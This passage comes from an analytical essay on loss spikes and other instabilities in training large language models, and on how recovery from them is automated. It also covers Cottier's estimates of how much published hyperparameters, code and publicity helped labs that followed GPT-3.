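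These results help explain why BigScience's chance discovery worked. They are less conclusive about GLM-130B, which arranged its normalization differently. They also suggest that labs copied a source of instability when they copied Megatron-LM's starting values.

Experiments on models of GPT-3's size are too expensive to repeat often, so Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, tried to reproduce the failures of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate. They reproduced two. In one, the attention scores grow until each token attends to only one other token. In the other, the output layer's scores for possible next tokens drift far below zero late in training.

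The remedies that laboratories had used on large models worked on the small ones too. For attention, the remedy is to normalize the vectors that attention compares (qk-layernorm). For the output layer, it is to add a small penalty to the loss:

0.0001 × (log Z)²

The penalty, known as z-loss, keeps the scores from drifting because Z is the sum of their exponentials. With both remedies, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate 5,000 times GPT-3's.

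Wortsman and colleagues also used the growth of attention scores in small models to predict that a larger model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, and then confirmed the prediction. A lab could use this method to find a problem before paying for a full-size trial like BigScience's. But the method covers only slow divergence, and they did not study sudden spikes.

### What research in 2026 confirms and corrects

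In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied the slow failure of the output layer. They call it a time bomb because a run can look healthy for most of its length and then diverge permanently. They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens each, about 12 times as much text as the Chinchilla results recommend for that size. Two runs with different learning rates were almost identical for most of training, but then the loss of the run with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered.

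In their explanation, Adam rescales the updates for common and rare tokens differently, which makes the average score of the whole vocabulary drift. With exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But BF16 has few digits, so it rounds large numbers coarsely. For example, it stores both 300.1 and 300.9 as 300, which erases a difference that would make one token more than twice as likely as the other.

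In a test with a 28-million-parameter model, the run with the output layer entirely in BF16 diverged first. A run in mixed precision diverged later, and one with the output layer in FP32 stayed stable to the end. The scores grew in all three runs, so growth alone was not enough to cause divergence.

These experiments partly support Molybog and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam in the output layer only, the time bombs disappeared. This is a small version of the test the Meta researchers had asked for. But Adam did no such damage in FP32, and the mechanism is a slow drift rather than a sudden alignment of gradients.

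The work also qualifies the 2022 lesson that laboratories should switch from FP16 to BF16. BF16's wide range prevents overflow, but its low precision can make long runs fail in a different way. This probably doesn't explain the trouble at Meta or BigScience, whose models trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter, compared with about 240 in these experiments. The precision test also used a learning rate more than 1,000 times GPT-3's, so nobody yet knows how soon a large model with ordinary settings would fail from low precision.

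Google's remedy for spikes, skipping the batch that triggered them, looks weaker than it did in 2022. Chen and colleagues found that in small models it only postponed the next spike, even when they also restored Adam's averages. Adding adjustable scale factors to the normalization layers greatly reduced these spikes in five paired comparisons.

### Spikes in six open models

The best recent record of instability in large models is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It covers six models, and the team released the training text, code, logs and 380 checkpoints. The largest model has 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion of them for each token, unlike GPT-3, a dense model that uses all of its parameters for every token. Pre-training it on 15.1 trillion tokens still took about seven times GPT-3's compute.

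The K2 Team counted a spike whenever the loss exceeded its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. A rollback meant going back more than 250 updates, the usual distance between checkpoints.

| Model | Updates | Peak learning rate | Spikes | Share of spikes in the first 40% of the run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 67 | 91% | 3 |
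| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 226 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 509 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 105 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 33 | 67% | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 267 | 49% | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 109 | 62% | 11 |

The largest model needed the most rollbacks per update, but size does not explain the other differences in the table. The 7-billion-parameter model had almost five times as many spikes as the 32-billion one, even though both trained on the same text in the same order. The learning-rate schedule seems to affect when spikes occur. Only the smallest model's learning rate fell during the run, and its spikes came mostly at the start. The other models stayed at their peak rate, which the K2 Team suspects is why their spikes continued.

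The K2 Team credits part of its models' stability to a new form of normalization. Ordinary normalization lets a single number grow as large as the square root of the model's width. The team lowered that limit by splitting each token's numbers into groups and normalizing each group separately. Its rollback counts give the claim only mixed support. The 7-billion-parameter model had the lowest limit of the six models (32, compared with 78 for the largest), yet it had the most rollbacks, with 43 compared with 40 across the largest model's two phases combined.

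The records also show that large gradients give little warning of a spike. An unusually large gradient roughly doubled the odds of a spike, but only in the last ten updates before it began. The K2 Team thinks this rise may already be part of the spike. Takase and colleagues may still be right that gradient growth causes spikes, but it doesn't warn engineers early enough to prevent them.

### When to go back

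The K2 Team automated the simplest decisions about restarts. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the recent losses of the 375-billion-parameter run. If ten in a row exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, it restarted training from the last checkpoint before the trouble. Engineers stepped in when this was not enough.

Near update 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from update 199,500, but the loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that reached update 199,538. Going back to update 196,000 got the model past that point. New spikes appeared a little later, and the run restarted more than forty times from update 200,500 before a rollback to 200,000 solved the problem. If each attempt ran until the next half-hourly check, those restarts alone could have taken most of a day.

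The K2 Team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts, because these can be a sign of a bad checkpoint. An engineer then decides how far to go back. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 updates, or about 141 billion tokens, nearly half of what GPT-3 was trained on. That was less than 1 percent of the training for the K2 Team's model, but a GPT-3-scale project in 2021 could hardly have redone that much work.

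Another laboratory could not copy the program's thresholds unchanged. When the K2 Team changed its mixture of text between the two phases, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 before falling to 0.98. A normal loss in the second phase was therefore above the 0.97 threshold, even though the model and the cluster were the same.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, responded differently when training Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters that uses about 29 billion per token. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), its Ling Team explains that narrow loss spikes do little harm but wide ones can damage the model. When a wide spike begins, the software skips the update, saves the text and retries the step. If the spike returns, the software lowers the learning rate for that step, the kind of change Meta's engineers had made by hand.

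The Ling Team reports that its final setup had no wide spikes or divergences. The team had also added a normalization to the output layer and a z-loss to the part of the model that chooses which parameters to use, so the retry rule may not be the main reason. Neither team compared its rule with the other's on the same model, so a new laboratory can copy either one but has no evidence about which would lose less time.

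### Finding faults in machines

The Ling Team found that a malfunctioning chip or a slow server could produce a loss spike, as could a mathematical problem. Retrying the step with the same text can help distinguish the two kinds of cause, because a random hardware error is unlikely to happen twice in the same place. The team also built XPUTimer, a program that records when important operations start and finish on each chip and uses those times to locate a fault.

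Supercomputer centers now teach how to handle failures. Foreman (2026) presents the methods of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, in course slides titled *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*. He recommends requesting spare servers, for example 522 for a job that needs 512. If a server fails, the software replaces it with a spare and restarts training from a checkpoint.

In May 2026, one of Argonne's jobs stopped producing output after 37 updates, with no error message. After 30 minutes without output, the software ended the job, replaced one server that had not been identified as the cause, and started again. The job then ran normally until its time limit. Laboratories can therefore automate recovery without always diagnosing the fault, which reduces the need for an experienced engineer on duty at night.

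Foreman also explains how often to save checkpoints. The time spent saving should roughly equal the time lost to repeated work after crashes. Saving Argonne's 20-billion-parameter model stops training for about 24 seconds. If the run crashes every three hours and loses half an interval each time, the best interval T in seconds satisfies

24 / T = T / (2 × 10,800)

This gives 720 seconds, or 12 minutes. Saving in the background shortened the pause to about 5 seconds, but when too many servers wrote at once, they competed with the training traffic and brought down the whole job. Argonne solved this by limiting how many servers could write at the same time.

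Some faults still take specialists a long time to find. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (Penke, John and colleagues, 2025) describes a network fault at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Network adapters briefly lost their connections, mainly in large jobs, and the engineers had trouble reproducing the fault in smaller ones. They reduced the disconnections by fitting magnetic beads to the cables and changing the software's timeout settings. A bug in Megatron-LM was also ending runs at seemingly random times, so a crash could come from either the network or the code. The engineers eventually worked around the bug by using fewer processor cores to load data.

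### Fitting the code to the cluster

The Jülich engineers were working on OpenGPT-X, a German project that trained a 7-billion-parameter model for European languages. The project began in 2022 with BigScience's version of Megatron-DeepSpeed, chosen over Meta's code for its documentation and community support. It later switched to Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which was more actively maintained. After the switch, each training update took 75 percent less time.

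Penke and colleagues attribute the gain to Nvidia's optimized GPU programs. The project was also adopting other improvements, such as a faster attention calculation called FlashAttention 2, so the switch may not account for all of the gain. A laboratory that downloads open code and stops updating it can quickly fall behind, but keeping up also takes work. Foreman reports that Argonne merged changes from the code it builds on 46 times in seven weeks. Since any change could alter the training, his team ran 50 training updates as a test after each merge and checked that the results were exactly the same.

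Published advice about dividing a model among GPUs doesn't suit every machine. Nvidia recommends tensor parallelism within a server, but Penke and colleagues found that pipeline parallelism was faster on JURECA, another Jülich machine, because its servers lack the fast links that Nvidia's advice depends on. The K2 Team, whose GPUs had 141 GB of memory each, used no pipeline parallelism. It combined tensor parallelism with a method equivalent to stage 3 of ZeRO, much as Meta had done for OPT-175B.

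Even starting a program can be difficult on a large machine. Loading PyTorch requires thousands of small file requests, and when 50,000 processes load it at once, they overwhelm the shared storage system. Argonne wrote and published a tool that copies the software to a few servers, which then pass it on to others. It can supply 4,096 servers in under 13 minutes. The Jülich engineers submitted a fix to PyTorch after it failed to recognize their network cards. If its developers accept such a fix, later users don't need to know about the problem.

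### Problems in the data

The repeated spikes in the K2 Team's run are consistent with Google's experience with PaLM. Some attempts failed repeatedly at almost the same update, presumably on the same text, but a run from an earlier checkpoint got through. Searching for bad documents would therefore have missed part of the cause. Chen and colleagues found that ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes but made the model learn less well.

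Other data problems never show up as spikes. The Ling Team noticed that test results sometimes became abnormal after the model trained on a particular stretch of text. To find the cause, it labeled the test questions and the training text by the abilities they involved, such as mathematics, and looked for text whose labels matched those of the poor results. This method requires a good set of tests and someone to judge whether a poor result is more than chance.

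Small trials can also lead a lab to choose the wrong mixture of text. The K2 Team chose its mixture by predicting test scores at full size instead of comparing the scores of small models, which led it to use more web pages. It then published most of the resulting training text, 21.6 terabytes in total. A lab that reuses a dataset on which several models have already been trained successfully avoids much of the work of finding the dataset's faults, but a team that needs different languages or subjects still has to check its own text.

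### What a new cluster still demands

The Ling Team had to relearn much of this when it moved its training between five types of chip. It checked that basic operations gave matching results on each type before it began large-scale training, but the loss still fell differently from one type to another. The engineers had to compare every part of the model in the forward pass and then in the backward pass. They found errors in tensor parallelism, communication and the calculation of additional losses. Each error seemed negligible by itself, but together they changed the result over many updates. After the corrections, versions of Ling-Plus trained on two types of chip scored almost the same on most tests.

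Published advice can do little to prevent failed runs, as Argonne found when it tried to train a model with 80 billion parameters. By 2026 its engineers could read the accounts from Meta, BigScience and Tsinghua, as well as the research on stability. They ran short tests to choose a learning rate for each optimizer, yet runs with three optimizers failed at updates 5, 9 and 14. Foreman blames BF16 at the model's width of 9,216 and recommends a long warmup and gradient clipping. Those remedies would also help if the learning rate had been too high, so their success does not establish the cause.

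Laboratories can now share remedies, monitoring programs and recovery procedures effectively by publishing them, because another team can copy them or run them as code. A laboratory starting today could avoid many of the failures that delayed Meta and BigScience by months. It would still need full-size tests on its own machines and engineers who can work out whether a problem comes from a faulty network card or a badly chosen learning rate.

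Published lessons can also change as people pass them on. Foreman's slides list "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM, but Hugging Face reported a single spike that recovered by itself. Students would have to read the original account to learn why BLOOM's training went so smoothly.

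## How much time and money the published materials saved

Besides judging whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3, Cottier estimated how much time and money each kind of publication saved the developers who followed GPT-3. His study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), covers nine models, including GPT-3. He defined a GPT-3-like model by compute, at least 10²³ operations, rather than by parameter count.

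He gives most answers as a best guess with a 90 percent interval, a range he thinks is 90 percent likely to contain the true value. For materials that OpenAI withheld, the table shows how much he thinks releasing them would have saved.

| Material | Project | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (published) | Any replication of GPT-3 | 8% of total compute, or $440,000 | 1–20%, or $68,000 to $1.6 million |
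| Hyperparameters (published) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| Training code (withheld) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Training code (withheld) | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| A large dataset and the code to prepare it (withheld) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

### The hyperparameters

The 8 percent began as a guess. Cottier first supposed that finding good hyperparameters for a new model of this kind takes 35 percent of a project's compute. A researcher at an AI company told him it was maybe 10 percent, and certainly between 1 and 30. He gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own:

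(3 × 10% + 35%) / 4 ≈ 16%

He then halved the result, because a laboratory without OpenAI's list could have started from the settings of other published models. To convert the percentage into dollars, he used his estimate that Meta spent $6 million on compute for OPT-175B, including preliminary experiments and failed runs.

Meta's engineers put the cost of their idle cluster at $2,500 an hour, so $440,000 would pay for about a week. That sum may be too low for Meta, because a week is enough for perhaps one serious trial at full size, and the team spent a month on failed runs even with OpenAI's settings to fall back on.

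The detailed part of the study estimates that copying hyperparameters saved two weeks on GPT-NeoX-20B, while Rethink Priorities' summary of the same work gives one month, with an interval of zero to three months. The evidence is not enough to determine which estimate is more accurate.

DeepMind's finding that GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on was probably worth more than OpenAI's list. The corrected formula implies a saving of about 40 percent, or roughly $700,000 on a final run that Cottier estimates cost $1.7 million. But DeepMind published the finding in March 2022, two months after Meta finished training.

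### The code OpenAI kept

The two estimates for training code cover only what GPT-3's own code would have added, because EleutherAI already had Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, and Meta already had Megatron-LM. Cottier considers Megatron-LM's contribution hard to quantify and gives no number for it. He expects that it greatly reduced the expertise a team needed to start such a project, and that its efficiency probably saved money too. He thinks followers could have afforded the software if Nvidia had sold it. Its openness still mattered, because laboratories need to combine such code with their own and often have to change it extensively.

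He based his estimate of two months for GPT-NeoX-20B on the history of the project's code, which volunteers worked on for more than a year. The volunteers were part-time, so a full-time team would have saved less time. The volunteers would also have had to adapt GPT-3's code to their own machines. More importantly, they finished their own code months before the GPUs arrived, so having GPT-3's code probably would not have led to an earlier release.

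Meta, by contrast, already had a cluster running. A program that had already trained GPT-3 might have saved it two weeks of cluster time, which cost about $840,000, almost twice the estimated value of the hyperparameters. The two weeks are a guess based on the length of Meta's logbook, which covers about 11 weeks. The guess is plausible because a bug in the code for splitting layers ruined some of Meta's early runs, and a program that had already trained GPT-3 would presumably not have contained that bug.

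Cottier thinks that code released a year or more after a model does little to help the leading companies. He was 90 percent confident that the code for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up the development of future models at companies such as Google and OpenAI by no more than a month, because those companies had their own programs.

### Compute and expertise

According to Rethink Priorities, access to compute was the main obstacle for groups trying to replicate GPT-3, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. The average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. Data cost even less, and collecting GPT-3's raw text would have cost about $660,000.

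Cottier acknowledges that salaries are a poor measure of how hard it is to find people who can do the work. The ratio also depends on whose time is counted. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay on the economics of GPT-3, puts the model's training compute at $5 million and guesses that labor cost another $10 million. That guess takes OpenAI's overall size into account, whereas Cottier counted only the project team.

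Expertise and compute are also hard to separate because inexperienced teams waste compute on failed runs. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that a newcomer needs enough compute for several attempts, "since the first try will probably not work".

EleutherAI might have shown which obstacle mattered more if it had received enough GPUs. Sid Black, one of its members, estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the group had the skills to replicate GPT-3. Cottier thought this was overconfident because the group had never faced the problems of a full-size run. He said only that the group would have had a more than 20 percent chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough compute from the start.

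### How skill reduces the bill

Cottier also built a simple model of the exchange between skill and money:

budget = K × D × P / U

P is the price of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations on rented A100s running at their theoretical peak, about $0.82 million at Google's 2022 rates. U is utilization. K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, so a team that needs few trials has a low K. D is the fraction of the normal rental price that the team pays, which he sets at 0.3 for a laboratory that owns its GPUs.

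| Budget | K | U | D | Resulting cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 | 50% | 0.30 | $0.98 million | A leading AI laboratory |
| $3 million | 4 | 40% | 0.35 | $2.9 million | A start-up with at least $10 million and four experienced engineers |
| $10 million | 5 | 30% | 0.63 | $8.6 million | Four people with two years' experience between them |

He means experience working full-time on models with at least a billion parameters. He is more cautious about the low end in his summary, where he says that even $2 million would be enough only for the top three to seven laboratories.

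The inexperienced team pays almost nine times as much as the leading laboratory. Renting GPUs instead of owning them accounts for a factor of 2.1, and skill accounts for the remaining factor of about 4.2. Avoiding failed trials saves more than increasing speed. Reducing K from 5 to 2 cuts the bill by 60 percent, while raising utilization from 30 to 50 percent cuts it by 40 percent. Programs like Megatron-LM mainly improve utilization, while recipes and logbooks can reduce the number of trials.

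The projects' own records suggest that the model is too pessimistic about newcomers. Estimated roughly from emissions, K was 2 at Meta and 2.7 at BigScience. EleutherAI used only a third of its compute for preliminary work, so its K was 1.5, and it reached 38 percent utilization. However, its model was much smaller than GPT-3, and the group had already trained several others. All three projects also worked from published settings and code, which may partly explain their low K values.

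### Better GPUs or better knowledge

Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (interval $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B (interval $1.5 million to $2.3 million). His estimates of the total costs, including trial and error, are $49 million and $6 million respectively. He estimates that 25 people produced GPT-3 and 11 produced OPT-175B.

He attributes the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run mainly to hardware. OpenAI used V100s and Meta used A100s. The two chips rented for a similar price in 2022, but the A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed and, in the version he compares, 2.5 times the memory. He says it can be up to six times as efficient.

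The reported utilization figures allow a rough breakdown. They are 21 percent for GPT-3 and 47 percent for OPT-175B, but Meta's figure counts the repeated forward pass. Without it, Meta's utilization falls to about 35 percent. If OpenAI's figure already excludes such work, the useful computation per GPU-hour rose by a factor of

2.5 × 35 / 21 ≈ 4.2

The remaining factor of 1.7 would have to come from a lower price per GPU-hour. Better software can explain at most the rise in utilization, which is also a factor of 1.7, and the A100's larger memory probably explains part of that rise. Cottier doubts that laboratories measure utilization in the same way.

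*Are we in an AI overhang?* puts the cost of GPT-3's final run at only $5 million. If that figure is right, the cost fell by a factor of three, and the A100's higher peak speed would explain nearly all of the drop.

The $1.7 million for OPT-175B also appears to leave out the time Meta lost during its run, which cost roughly another $1.7 million. Cottier's $6 million total looks sounder, since three months of Meta's cluster at $2,500 an hour comes to about $5.5 million. On these figures, interruptions and divergences cost Meta about four times as much as OpenAI's hyperparameters saved it.

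### Publicity and the diffusion cascade

Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped followers, donated or sponsored compute second, and open training tools third. The main examples of sponsorship are the GPUs CoreWeave provided to EleutherAI and the supercomputer time the French state provided for BLOOM.

The GPT-3 paper attracted little public attention. OpenAI tried to avoid hype in writing it and did not publish its usual blog post. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak. That peak came in the week of 19 July 2020, after people with access to the model through OpenAI's online service had posted examples of what it could do. Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, traced the same rise on Twitter. The most popular posts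 he found showed GPT-3 writing working code.

Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether the cause was the paper, the excitement that followed or inside information. The people he asked disagreed. One researcher thought GPT-3 had led other laboratories to pursue larger models about a year early. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said it "did add an organizational push" to work that had already begun. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising.

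He also estimated how early GPT-3 was compared with the growth of training compute up to then. The average trend would have reached its level 25 months later, and the upper edge of the trend 2 months later. The researcher's answer was 12 months. He weighted these at 30, 50 and 20 percent:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The separate answers range from 2 to 25 months, so the result depends heavily on the weights. He then used his judgment to reduce the result to six months.

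DeepMind and Google could read the same paper, but he estimates that DeepMind took 7 months to produce a better model and Google took 18. Publication helps a laboratory only if its managers decide to act on it, and he thinks Google had the engineers, data and machines but was paying less attention to larger language models.

Cottier calls the combined effect of many smaller publications a diffusion cascade. While a developer keeps its model private, others release tools, datasets, smaller models and descriptions of their methods. Each release fills a gap for the next team, until someone can build an equivalent model. EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, filled such a gap for AI21 Labs and Meta. Cottier rates the importance of open tools to the cascade at 5 out of 5, accumulated details from papers at 4, and smaller models and datasets at 3 each.

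The cascade is a reason not to add up his separate estimates. He halved his estimate of the value of OpenAI's hyperparameters because other papers offered substitutes. If those papers had been missing too, the lack of OpenAI's hyperparameters would have mattered more. Withholding everything could therefore have delayed followers by much more than the sum of the individual delays.

### Whether a high-school student could do it

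The strongest claim about how much open code helped comes from Shevlane's study of GPT-2. According to Cottier, a Brown University graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 said in that study that with the Megatron code and enough money, "a high school student could do it". Cottier makes a similar claim about replicating GPT-3 with the version of Megatron-LM that Nvidia released in 2021.

The claim is believable for GPT-2. Two master's students with no prior experience in language modeling say in *OpenGPT-2*, the announcement of the Brown replication, that they reproduced many of OpenAI's results. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, which is close to the most that ordinary data parallelism can train on 32 GB GPUs, so a newcomer has little need to split the model across GPUs.

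GPT-3 is more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Skilled teams at Meta, BigScience and Tsinghua all used Megatron-LM at that scale, and they failed repeatedly before they succeeded. A student with Nvidia's example script and a suitable cluster could probably have started training GPT-3 in 2021, but would have had little chance of finishing without help.

If "enough money" covers any number of failed runs, or the salaries of people who know how to prevent them, then the money pays for the missing expertise and the claim is no longer much about the code. The claim is probably closer to the truth today, because a beginner could copy BLOOM's program, settings and number format. But Argonne's recent failures with an 80-billion-parameter model suggest that it is still too strong.

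### How far to trust the numbers

Cottier consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. That is a reasonable number for a study of this kind, but some of the most important figures depend on one or two conversations and his own intuition. He acknowledges that he has little hard evidence for many of his main conclusions.

The study also has no control group. Every follower he studied could read the GPT-3 paper, and those that did not use Megatron-LM differed from the others in money, staff and chips. Nobody can observe how long Meta would have taken without OpenAI's settings. The study covers only projects that produced a model and described it, so it omits teams that tried and gave up, which might have shown more clearly what the published materials lacked.

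His intervals may also be too narrow. In the same study, he estimated that spending on compute for the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would be 20 percent of the spending on compute to develop it, with an interval of 10 to 68 percent. He later concluded that for the most successful models, use takes much more compute than development. He used the same method for his other intervals, though one miss is not enough to discredit them. He also now doubts that OPT-175B successfully replicated GPT-3, so the $6 million may be the cost of a weaker model than GPT-3.

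### If OpenAI or Nvidia had published less

DeepMind and Google mostly didn't need OpenAI's settings or Nvidia's code, but without knowing about GPT-3 they might have lacked proof that a much larger model was worth building. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 entirely secret, a reasonable guess for the delay is Cottier's six months, though DeepMind's would probably have been shorter because it had already started. Withholding only the paper would have delayed them less, since the public demonstrations would still have shown what the model could do. OpenAI did hold the paper back for a while, and Cottier estimates that it could have been ready four months sooner.

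Companies such as Naver and AI21 Labs needed the same proof before spending millions of dollars, and they also needed training software. Without Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, they would probably have lost months writing their own. Meta already had its own system for dividing a model's training data among GPUs, so it might have lost only weeks. But its five engineers had three months, and losing even a few weeks would have left too little time for a full run.

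EleutherAI would probably have finished later without the open tools. Even with them, the volunteers needed more than half a year to write a program that could handle a model of GPT-3's size. If they had started from nothing, they might not have been ready when the GPUs arrived.

A delay could also have prevented groups with borrowed machines from training at all. Tsinghua had its GPUs for only 60 days. Without Megatron-DeepSpeed, BigScience might have had no time for its failed trial in 2021. It might then have discovered the dangers of FP16 only during the final run, when it was too late to start again.
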